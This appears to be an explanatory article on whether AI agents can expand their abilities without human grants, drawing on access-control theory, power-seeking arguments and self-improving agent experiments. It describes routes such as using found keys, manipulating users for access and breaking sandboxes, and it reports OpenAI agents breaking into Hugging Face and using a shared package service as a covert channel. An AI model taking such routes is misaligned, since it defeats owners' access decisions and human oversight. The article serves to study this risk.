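# Whether AI agents can expand their own affordances without human grants

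## What it means for an agent to gain an ability nobody gave it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can carry out many steps towards a task. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent reads a file, runs a command, looks at the result and chooses the next command, and the person who set the task may see only the final output. Developers began to deploy such systems widely from late 2023, above all for writing software. Whoever sets up an agent gives it certain abilities. The question is whether it can then gain others that nobody gave it, such as new software, tools of its own making, passwords, computing power or running copies of itself. This matters because one of the main ways people limit what agents can do is to choose what to give them.

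Suppose an employee at a small firm asks a coding agent to fix an invoicing program that crashes on some invoices. The language model in the agent only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, turns the text into actions, returns the results to the model and keeps a record of earlier steps. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised average success on a standard set of software problems by almost 40% over the strongest model with only a basic scaffold.

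The firm's agent has a shell, a text interface to the operating system through which it can list and edit files, start programs and open network connections. The invoicing program relies on packages, which are bundles of code that other programmers have published, and the agent can download more from a public repository. All this happens in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate what runs inside it from other systems. The project folder may contain credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that a service accepts as proof of the right to use it. The firm might also connect the agent to a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents through a standard interface. These tools could let the agent look up customers or send email, for example. The dominant standard for tool servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which appeared in November 2024.

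### Affordances and grants

What an agent can do depends on both the model and its surroundings. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues from the London testing organisation Apollo Research, defines available affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system has in its surroundings. It distinguishes three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities include these, plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could make available to itself from its current situation. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 may fail to add two six-digit numbers, but it can use a browser it has been given to find a calculator that nobody gave it and get the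 sum there.

The firm's agent can already read, edit and run the invoicing code and install packages. If someone has published a package that extracts text from scanned paper, the agent could install it and read scanned invoices, so that capability is reachable. Recent experiments and incidents offer evidence about how wide the gap between contextual and reachable capabilities is, and how much of it an agent can cross without anyone's consent.

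Consent needs a term of its own. A grant is a decision, by a person entitled to make it, that an agent may use a given resource. It comes close to what Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, call a permission, an authorisation to exercise a capability through an affordance. Affordance and permission can come apart in both directions. An agent may have technical access to a social media site and no authorisation to publish posts there, or it may have the authorisation and no way of getting to the site. (Security theory has a stricter vocabulary, in which permission is what an agent may do directly and authority is everything it can bring about through its permissions.)

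Sharkey and colleagues suggest requiring agents to request human permission before they go on the internet, spend money, start new instances of themselves or run code. Each important affordance would then have its own grant. In practice, oversight is looser and varies. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, cites a survey of organisations that deploy agents in which 68% limited them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human intervenes. Stein also notes that users can configure coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code to take many steps from a single prompt. One broad instruction then has to cover what would otherwise be many separate decisions.

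### How far a grant stretches

Whether an agent gained an ability without a grant is therefore a matter of degree. Suppose an employee has told the agent to install whatever it needs, and the agent downloads a package for reading dates. The employee has never heard of that package, but the general grant covers it, as a travel budget covers a train ticket. A package that lets the agent send email from the firm's address is a harder case. The instruction's wording covers it, but the employee probably would not have approved it if asked about it specifically.

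Suppose the agent has permission to read a configuration file and finds a key to the customer database in it. Usually nobody decided that the agent should be allowed to use the key, because someone left it there carelessly or put it there for another program. But some projects keep test keys in their files so that anyone working on the code can run the tests, and an agent that uses one of those is doing what the firm expects. The two kinds of file can look much alike, which makes such cases hard to judge, both for the agent at the time and for someone reading the log later.

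An agent that breaks a control acts outside anything it was granted. A login page, network block or sandbox wall enforces someone's decision to refuse access, and defeating it violates that decision. Security testers only seem to be an exception, because the system's owner has agreed in advance to let them attack it. That agreement does not cover anyone else's systems.

Who grants the ability also matters. The employee can let the agent use the firm's test machine but not a stranger's server, however clear the instruction is.

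### Four routes to a new ability

An agent that lacks an ability can build it, find that access to it was left open, buy it or ask for it, or break a control to get it.

Building a tool requires the least from the outside world. If the firm's agent has no tool for comparing two thousand old invoices with the new output, it can write a script to do so. A general grant to write code covers most cases of this kind. But code inside the sandbox can't create money, processors, or a right that another party has to recognise. For example, a script can send a request to the customer database, but the database will still require a password.

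An agent can gain an ability by finding unprotected access, such as a key in a configuration file, an internal tool server with no login, or a spare machine on the same network that accepts connections from anyone. The agent doesn't defeat any safeguard, so there may be no alarm and no trace beyond an ordinary-looking line in a log. Whether it had a grant depends on what the owner of the key or the machine had decided, if the owner had decided anything.

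When an agent gains an ability by buying it or asking for it, another party has to consent. The agent might ask the employee for the database password. If the employee types it in, that is an ordinary grant, provided the employee had the right to give it and understood the request. Stix and colleagues worry about the second condition because they expect that highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into handing over more affordances. An agent with a payment tool could instead rent a server from a company that sells to anyone who can pay. The company has consented, but the owner of the money may never have considered whether the agent should have a server.

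For the firm's agent, breaking a control would mean escaping the sandbox or getting into the database without a valid password. OpenAI agents broke controls in July 2026, when they got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent can also combine routes. It can use a tool it built to find a key, use the key to open an account, and use the account to pay for a server. A list of single steps may therefore understate how far an agent can get.

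### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Whether an agent takes any of these routes depends on its capability (whether it succeeds when it tries), its propensity (how often it tries without being told to) and its opportunity (whether its surroundings contain anything to build with, find, buy or break). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for makers of the most advanced general-purpose models, makes similar distinctions. It lists self-replication as a capability, "power-seeking" as a propensity, and access to tools and computational power as affordances, and it treats each as a separate source of risk.

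Evidence rarely covers capability, propensity and opportunity together. When researchers instruct a model to copy itself to another machine, and supply the machine, they measure capability but learn nothing about propensity, and they have created the opportunity themselves. When they give an agent its ordinary task and plant a key in its folder, they learn how often it uses the key, but they have again created the opportunity. A survey of unprotected servers on the internet covers only opportunity. A real incident involves all three, which makes it valuable, but it can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many similar agents had a similar chance and didn't take it.

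Propensity is the hardest to establish. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a single success in any setting demonstrates a capability, but establishing a propensity requires a representative sample of settings, of which there are a great many. They add that behavioural tests cannot conclusively show that a system lacks a capability. The tests are also becoming less trustworthy as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models increasingly identify some tasks as evaluations and behave differently in them than in real use.

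*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) regards experiments on replication and resistance to shutdown as progress beyond speculation, because they measure how specific capabilities emerge with a particular model, scaffold, environment, task and budget. That seems about right, though those conditions are easy to forget when results are reported in the news. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the available evaluations, finds "weak plausibility" for scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. It attributes the weakness to immature evaluation methods and warns against concluding from it that the risk is low.

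### What the two sides disagree about

The dispute is about what people can learn from the agents of 2024 to 2026. It reflects a worry that Joe Carlsmith examined in June 2024 in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. The worry is that people have to get alignment (roughly, making AI systems act as their makers intend) right on a first critical try, and cannot learn from failures. Carlsmith ties that try to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Before such a point, people survive their failures and can study them.

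One side holds that the models of these years were safe to learn from partly because people decided what they could reach. If the firm's agent misbehaves in its sandbox, the firm loses an afternoon and learns something. Stix and colleagues supply the main premise, that a system without an affordance cannot exercise the capability that depends on it. An agent with no access to cloud accounts cannot give itself more servers, however well it understands cloud accounts. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, holds that limiting an AI system's options can help prevent rogue behaviour, alongside work on its motivations.

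The other side replies that giving an agent a shell and a network connection already hands over that decision, because the agent then chooses its own affordances with each command it runs. This argument also draws on Stix and colleagues, who observe that an agent with permission to execute arbitrary code can do so without its overseer's knowledge, which leaves the human practically out of the loop. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a much more confined case, a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal for talking to researchers. If it were capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities would be dangerously large even though its contextual capabilities were small.

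The main question is whether people set affordances independently of the model. Sharkey and colleagues treat affordances and absolute capabilities as separate quantities, but they expect that the two may rise together at high levels of capability, because the most capable systems are the most likely to be targeted for theft and to be able to copy themselves out. If people control affordances, they can learn a fair amount about a stronger model from experience with a weaker one under the same restrictions, but they can learn much less if stronger models can expand their own affordances. A record of an agent staying within its grants would not settle the question, because the agent may lack the skill or the tendency to exceed them, and human limits can be credited only where they were what held it back.

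Meanwhile, people have been granting agents more abilities. The UK AI Security Institute identified more than 1,000 finance-focused tool servers among 27,899 public listings and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. It tracked new publications from December 2024 to July 2025. Servers at the top two levels, which can read data and also take actions such as transferring assets, increasingly dominated new releases, with the sharpest increase between June and July 2025. The count covers only public listings, and the institute did not check whether the servers could do what their publishers claimed.

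In a separate, later count of 177,436 tools from all fields, Stein found that the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something in the world, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Downloads show what developers install, which is only a rough guide to what agents use. When an agent pays a bill through a server its owner installed for that purpose, the owner has granted it that ability. Grants of this kind will make up much of any measured growth in what agents can do since 2024.

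Stein also reports that the share of new tool servers whose code shows signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Presumably a person asked for most of these servers, which is a grant of some kind. But Stein points out that when coding agents build tools for other agents, human effort no longer limits the number of tools, and that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents start building their own as needed.

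## What security theory and arguments about goals predict

Long before AI agents existed, designers of shared computers had to work out whether a user could ever gain access to something nobody had meant to share. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates the problem with a user, O'Hara, and a file, X. Checking O'Hara's current access to X is not enough, because O'Hara may be able to change the list of people who can open X, or change who may edit that list, and so on upwards. This problem is close to the question of reachable capabilities, and computer scientists have proved results about it that hold whatever goals the users and programs have. Separate research on the goals of AI systems addresses why a system would seek more than people gave it.

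### The access matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman stated the problem mathematically in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their model records who may do what in a table called the access matrix. The table has a row for each subject (something that can act, such as a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file or another subject). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as the right to read, change or own it.

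Commands change the table. Each command first checks that certain rights are present in certain cells, then carries out a fixed series of operations, each of which adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. In one of the paper's examples, a process called Sam creates two files and so becomes their owner, then lets another process, Joe, run one and read the other.

A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not have it, and a system is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can lead to a leak. Such leaks are often harmless. Sam, for example, was entitled to share those files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting trusted subjects from the table before checking whether the system is safe. For the firm with the invoicing program, that would mean leaving out the employee who knows the database password and checking whether the coding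 agent could still gain access to the database.

They proved that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every system. The proof uses the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells that each hold a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time, rewrites it and moves left or right according to fixed rules. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can tell for every such machine whether it will ever reach its final state.

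Harrison and colleagues showed how to simulate any Turing machine in an access matrix. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape and owns the subject that stands for the next cell. A right that a subject holds over itself stands for the symbol in its cell, and another right marks the head's position and the machine's state. Each rule of the machine becomes a command, and a command creates a new subject when the head moves past the end of the tape. The right that stands for the final state then leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could always detect leaks could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

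This result only rules out a single method that works for every system. Harrison and colleagues stress that someone may still be able to prove a particular system safe, and Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, complains that people often take the result to mean that nobody can ever prove a system safe.

Harrison and colleagues could decide the question only in narrow cases, though. One is a system in which every command performs a single operation. The shortest route to a leak then has a limited length, so a program can try all the possibilities. Such systems are too simple to be of much use, because a single command cannot even create a file and record its owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that the original proof for these systems had wrongly ignored commands that delete things, and repaired it. A ban on creating new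 subjects and objects also makes the question decidable, but every known method for answering it can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the table. With a ban on deletion instead, the question stays undecidable, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

An agent that can write and run programs has far more freedom than any of these restricted cases allows. Anyone who wants a guarantee about what it could reach has to design its environment so that a proof is possible.

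### Take-grant, and a right that spreads

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) took that approach in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*. They pointed out that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, which informal arguments tend to miss. They chose one set of rules for which a computer can find the answer quickly. Lipton and Snyder (1977) continued the work in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, and the result is the take-grant model.

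*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) sets out a version of the model with four rules. A subject with a "take" right over another entity can take any right that entity holds. A subject with a "grant" right over another entity can give it any right the subject holds. A subject can also create new subjects and objects, with whatever rights over them it likes, and can remove rights that it holds.

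Suppose there are three subjects, A, B and C, and a file, F. Only C can read F. These are all the rights at the start:

| | Over B | Over C | Over F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | grant | none | none |
| **B** | none | take | none |
| **C** | none | none | read |

A seems to be in a weak position. It can give rights to B, but it has no right to take anything from anyone, and nobody has a right to give it anything. Yet A can get to read F in five steps:

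1. B takes the right to read F from C.
2. A creates a new object, N, and gives itself take and grant rights over it.
3. A passes its grant right over N to B.
4. B grants the right to read F to N.
5. A takes the right to read F from N.

Every step follows the rules, and C, the only one who could read F at the start, did nothing. Snyder calls this theft, meaning that someone acquires a right without any original holder granting it. A needed B as an accomplice. Snyder also showed how to calculate the minimum number of subjects that must act, which here is two.

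The quick test does not have to search through sequences of steps. Bishop explains in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* that when take or grant rights connect a group of subjects, in either direction, any member can obtain any right that another member has. A, B and C form such a group, so A can get to F. More detailed conditions cover rights that pass through objects or between groups. A computer can check these conditions in time proportional to the size of the network, even though the subjects may create any number of new objects. If someone removed A's right over B before the first step, A would have no connection to the others, and no sequence of steps would get it to F.

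The test assumes that all the subjects cooperate, so it gives the worst case. That may be too pessimistic for people who distrust each other. The assumption is more realistic if A and B are two copies of the same model working on related tasks, or if B is a tool server that does whatever an agent asks.

Take-grant is a theoretical model, and its four rules don't match those of any ordinary operating system. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* considered whether the model applies to real computers and concluded that, with some extensions, it can help find security flaws in them.

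### Permission and authority

An agent can also affect something without obtaining a right to it. In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to a file of user accounts and Bob does not. But Bob can send messages to Alice, and if Alice writes whatever Bob asks into the file, Bob can change it. Miller would say that Bob has the authority to write to the file but not the permission. Authority depends on how other programs behave as well as on the permissions recorded in the system's tables.

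The firm's agent is in a similar position if it has no password for the customer database but can edit the invoicing program, which has one. The next time somebody runs the program, the agent's code will run with the program's access to the database, even though a list of the agent's permissions would not include the database.

Miller compares several ways of checking what a program might bring about. Listing its current permissions is trivial but misses indirect access of this kind. Working out exactly what it will eventually be able to cause is intractable, because that depends on what all the other programs will do. Assuming that every program will do anything its permissions allow is much easier and is safe, but it rules out many harmless arrangements. Miller prefers to rely on the known behaviour of a few programs, such as a "caretaker", a short program that passes requests on to a file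 until the owner switches it off. Anyone can read its code and see that it will stop when told to.

Nobody can prove that a language model won't do something its permissions allow, so a cautious analysis has to assume that it might, and look for guarantees in the simpler programs around it.

In the kind of system that Miller favours, a program can get access to an existing object only if another program that already has access passes it on. Passwords and keys complicate this because they are also data, and anyone who can read the data or work it out can use them. Permission to read the file where a key is stored therefore amounts to permission to use the service that the key opens. Bishop notes that systems that grant access through tickets normally keep the tickets out of reach of ordinary programs for this reason, but a key stored in a project folder has no such protection.

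### The confused deputy and least privilege

A program can also misuse its authority by mistake. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could collect statistics there, but that directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing file.

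The compiler had not been told to protect that file from customers, who had no right to write to it. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way of indicating which it was using. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because other files needed protection too and some customers had good reasons to write to that directory. Hardy's solution was to have the customer give the compiler access to a particular file instead of its name, so that the compiler could write the output only where the customer was allowed to put it.

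An AI agent can be either the customer or the compiler in such a mix-up. It is in the customer's place when it asks a more powerful tool server to write to a file, and it may get a result that nobody would have allowed it to produce directly. It is in the compiler's place when it uses its owner's authority to follow an instruction it finds in a stranger's document.

The best-known remedy is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend giving every program and user only the privileges needed for the job, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, point out that ordinary operating systems don't work like this. Solitaire needs only a window and perhaps a file for saved games, but it runs with all the player's authority and could read the player's email. They add that it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant the least permission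 or the least authority, and that the difference is enormous.

Either version is hard to apply to an agent. Someone can list what Solitaire needs, but an employee who asks an agent to find out why invoices are crashing doesn't yet know which files or packages the answer will involve. The privileges granted may therefore be too few for the agent to do the job, or far more than the job turns out to need.

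Saltzer and Schroeder also advise sharing as few mechanisms as possible between users, because information can pass through anything they share. (In July 2026, OpenAI agents used a shared package service as such a channel.)

All these analyses assume that the computer enforces its own rules. Miller explicitly sets aside covert channels, and Saltzer and Schroeder report that attempts to break into many different general-purpose systems had all succeeded. The analyses therefore cover what an agent can build, find or obtain from others, but a proof that an agent can't reach something doesn't protect against a bug in the software that is supposed to stop it.

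### Why a system might want more

None of this gives a program a reason to take the steps open to it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that such reasons would arise by default. Omohundro expects sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

A later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), uses the example of a chess robot. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it will develop subgoals of getting more of both. Making copies of itself and spreading them out would make the loss of any one copy matter less. The robot does not have to value money or survival for their own sake to pursue them, because both help it win at chess.

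The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. In a 2014 summary for the IEET, an American think tank, John Danaher wrote that anything likely to help an agent achieve its final goals, whatever they are and in a wide range of environments, is likely to become a subgoal of all agents. Bostrom's examples include self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

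That is a claim about most goals, and it is not obvious how to count goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) offers a way, using a standard model from reinforcement learning called a Markov decision process. The model has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another with certain probabilities, and a reward function that gives each state a number of points. An optimal policy chooses actions to earn as many points as possible, usually with later points counting for less. The paper defines the power of a state, roughly, as the best score an agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions.

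Suppose an agent has to go left or right. On the left there is only one place, L, where it will stay forever. On the right it can choose one of three places and will stay there forever. There are 24 ways to give the four places 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, one score each. Going left is best in the six where L gets 4 points, and going right is best in the other 18.

The theorem does not depend on these particular numbers. If a reward function makes going left best, swapping the points of L and X makes going right best. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own counterpart that favours right, so at least half of the rearrangements of any set of points favour going right. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli strengthened the bound and showed that in one example the share is at least three-quarters. The share rises with the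 number of options. They suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

### What the theorems assume

The first theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally in a world whose workings are completely known. It also requires that one choice leave the agent with all the options the other does, apart from a change of labels, plus some more. In the example, the agent gives up nothing by going right. If renting a server takes time and money, or makes it more likely that someone will shut the agent down, the agent gives something up to gain options, and the simple swapping argument no longer applies.

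Trained models are not optimal either, and training a model with a reward does not necessarily make that reward the model's goal. The 2022 paper answers part of this objection by replacing optimal policies with "retargetable" decision-makers, which are procedures whose choices change when someone changes their parameters, such as the reward used to train them. If changing the parameters can steer a procedure towards more outcomes of one kind than of another, most settings of the parameters will lead to the more numerous kind. This applies to procedures that are far from optimal, including some that learn by trial and error.

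But it still counts possible settings, and developers do not choose theirs at random. They train a coding agent on particular tasks, and usually train it to follow instructions and respect limits. Even if only one setting in a million led to an agent that stayed within its grants, developers might find it, because they are looking for it. They might also fail, and the theorems give some idea of how hard the search is. This is why Omohundro's qualification about counteracting the drives matters.

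In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis by asking what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. Gallow found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving the agent's own desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The last finding agrees with Turner and colleagues. But Gallow found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

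A more modest version of the argument is probably more relevant to the agents of 2024 to 2026. It requires only a task, an obstacle and training that rewards finishing the task. If the firm's agent can't test its repair without the database, and the project folder contains a key to the database, then using the key helps it do what the employee asked. It has little reason to rent a server, which would take time and do nothing for the invoices. This version predicts that agents will mostly seek the particular thing they are missing and seldom stockpile money or compute. Bostrom's version predicts more general acquisition, at least from systems with long-term goals.

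An access analysis could show the firm a path from the project folder to the customer database, and the argument about goals gives a reason why an agent might take it. Neither gives the rate at which agents would take it, because the access matrix contains no probabilities and the three-quarters in the theorem is a share of possible reward functions, not the chance that a real agent will seek power.

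## Experiments in which agents build their own tools

Since 2023, researchers have let agents build their own tools. In these experiments, people decided in advance that the agent could write programs, run them and, in some cases, rewrite its own scaffold. The scores therefore measure how much an agent gains by using the permissions it was given, not whether it can gain anything beyond them.

Two systems from 2023 established the approach that later experiments followed. Voyager played the computer game Minecraft by writing short programs. It stored the ones that worked in a library and reused them in harder tasks, which helped it collect more kinds of items and get further in the game. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, an expensive model wrote a small program for one type of problem, and a cheaper model then used it on other problems of that type. This mainly reduced costs, since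 the cheaper model's results were close to the expensive one's. Neither system could change the procedure by which it improved, a limit that *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes for Voyager.

### Writing tools in the middle of a task

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a scaffold of about a hundred lines of code whose only tool is a shell. The agent receives a bug report from a real software project. At each step it either runs a command or writes a script, which it can use as a tool and revise until it submits a repair. The instructions explain how to make such tools, and a standard message after every step reminds the agent to consider whether a new one would help. The agent keeps nothing from one bug report to the next.

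Many of its tools are simple. One searches the code, skips irrelevant folders and stops after 20 matches. Another edits files and reports whether the edit worked, which the usual shell command does not do. A few are more specialised, such as one that displays library catalogue records in readable form.

Alita, a general-purpose agent from 2025, starts with a web-browsing component and a few general modules. For each question, it first works out which tools it lacks. According to *MCP-Zero* (2025), Alita then searches the web for code, copies projects from GitHub, builds the environment they need and runs the result. It turns the tools that work into MCP servers and keeps them for later questions.

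*Phronix* (2026) gives Alita's score as 75.15% on GAIA, a set of questions that call for browsing, reading files and calculating. *Autogenesis* (2026) notes that a higher figure, 87.27%, allows three attempts at each question. It also warns that the systems compared on GAIA use different models, tools and budgets, so the ranking can't show how much of Alita's score comes from making tools. A test in which a different agent reused Alita's tool servers gives a little more evidence. That agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered 27.88% of the questions without the servers and 33.94% with them. But Alita had built the servers while working on GAIA, so they may have suited its questions unusually well.

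Agents probably use most of the tools they build only once. In *AgentOrchestra* (2025), a system with a tool-generating component produced more than 50 tools during testing and reused about 30% of them in later tasks.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, gave an agent its own source code to work on. Each round has four steps:

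1. The current version attempts a set of benchmark problems.
2. The program picks the best version so far. The benchmark score counts for half, and cost and speed for a quarter each.
3. That version reads the records of earlier versions, chooses one improvement and writes it into the code.
4. The new version attempts the same benchmarks.

The first version of the agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, but the agent soon wrote itself tools for changing a few lines at a time. The agent could edit the whole codebase, including the overseer. The overseer is a separate model that checks about every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has strayed from its task, and it can cancel the agent's work.

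*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds new versions of itself and archives every version that can still edit code. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a feature and adds it to create a new version. The new version tries ten problems, then fifty more if it can still edit code. The system gave itself finer editing tools and began making several attempts at a problem, with another model picking the best. Two ancestors of the winning agent on one benchmark had scored worse than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have missed that agent.

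The agent could change its prompts, tools and working methods, but not the rules for choosing parents or the hand-written procedure that turned test logs into instructions for the next change. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a general weakness, since most self-improving agents relied on fixed loops that people designed.

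In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a system edit the procedure it uses to change its own code. The system starts as one program with two parts. A task agent answers each problem with a single call to a model, and a "meta agent" with a shell and a file editor may rewrite anything in the program, including itself. The system added a lasting memory and a record of its own performance. These additions still helped when the researchers moved the system from reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to grading mathematics. In the main experiments, people still fixed how the system chose which earlier versions to modify and how it scored them.

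These experiments are all research programs that try to improve a benchmark score. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services such as Slack. It gathers conversations that went badly and then runs seven stages: it locates the fault, plans a repair, reviews the plan, has a separate coding agent write the code, reviews the code, scores the repaired agent on the same conversations, and decides whether to stop or repeat the process. MOSS tests each candidate in temporary, isolated containers and asks the user before replacing the live version. It restores the old version if the new one fails its health checks. In the published test, an automatic acknowledgement replaced the user's consent.

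The table shows the scores before and after. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that people have checked, and Polyglot contains coding tasks in several programming languages.

| System | What the agent could change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent | Scripts for the current task | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 problems | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its whole codebase | SWE-bench Verified, 50 problems | 17% | 53% |
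| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code, but not the search around it | SWE-bench Verified, a subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The same | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Its own code and its procedure for changing it | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| MOSS | The scaffold of OpenClaw | Four office tasks, scored from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

### How sturdy the gains are

The largest gains started from low scores. Robeyns and colleagues note that a five-minute time limit lowered their agent's first scores and that much of the early improvement came from faster editing. Hyperagents went from 0 to 0.710 at predicting which papers a conference would accept, but the first version scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task reached 0.590, and the difference between it and Hyperagents was not statistically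 significant. The result for MOSS comes from four tasks that were used both to guide the repair and to test it. The score on one task rose from 0.21 to 0.90, while the other three ended between 0.46 and 0.55, below the pass mark of 0.75.

The Darwin Gödel Machine offers better evidence of a general improvement, because Zhang and colleagues tested its scaffold on models and problems that were not used in the search. The scaffold, which evolved using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the score of the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. Evolving an agent on Polyglot and testing it on SWE-bench produced a smaller gain, from 20.0% to 24.5%. When the researchers had the original agent make every change, progress soon tapered off,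 which suggests that the improved versions were better at improving themselves.

Individual steps were much less reliable. The Self-Improving Coding Agent fell from 44% to 27% in its thirteenth round, then reached 53% in the fourteenth. The test had only 50 problems, so part of that swing may be noise. The agent gained little on mathematics and science questions. Its underlying reasoning model already did well on these, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the extra scaffolding interrupted the model's reasoning. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* also found that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor predictor of how much its descendants improve.

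Small samples can also overstate the gain. On a subset of 50 problems, making tools raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 62% to 76%, but on all 500 problems the gain was under five points. The reminder after each step also mattered. When Xia and colleagues removed it and left only the initial instructions, the agent made almost as many tools, about three per problem, but scored 64%. Permission to make tools was therefore not enough to get the full benefit. OpenAI's small GPT-5-Nano did far worse when it could make tools, falling from 44% to 14% on the same subset. It did not understand the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop.

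A weak model might fail because it writes poor tools or because it uses good ones badly. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested these causes separately in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, using seven models and three benchmarks. They had one model solve tasks while another read the records and updated the scaffold, and they varied the model in each role. The updates covered prompts, memories and "skills" (reusable written procedures), while the tool interfaces stayed fixed.

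Which model wrote the updates made little difference. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst models' updates differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. On one benchmark, updates from the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The ability to benefit from updates varied much more, and it did not consistently rise with general ability. On SWE-bench Verified, the weak Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points, the stronger Qwen3-235B gained 19.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Opus had less room to improve because it had solved 74.2% of the problems at the start. Qwen3-32B often failed to use the skills it had. On the benchmark built around skills, it opened at least one in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus, and it followed the ones it opened 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus.

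Lack of room for improvement can't fully explain the strong model's small gain, because Opus began at 25.6% on that same benchmark and gained only 5.8 points. On SWE-bench Verified, results for strong models are similar across the two papers, with gains of roughly three to five points. Self-made tools seem to help modestly when an agent already codes well and has a shell. A strong agent may also benefit from a tool that a much weaker one wrote.

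Cost affects how likely an agent is to build its own tools in ordinary use. The 15 rounds of the Self-Improving Coding Agent cost about $7,000 in model fees, and Xia and colleagues put a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine at about $22,000. An agent would be unlikely to start such a project while doing a routine task like fixing invoices. Writing tools during the task added only about 12 cents per problem with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

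### Efficiency and reach

The agents didn't need any new access to make these gains. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can combine ordinary commands to do what the search tool does, though with more steps and more room for error. The operating system normally applies the same permissions to a script the agent wrote as to a command it types, so the script can't open a connection that is blocked for the agent's commands.

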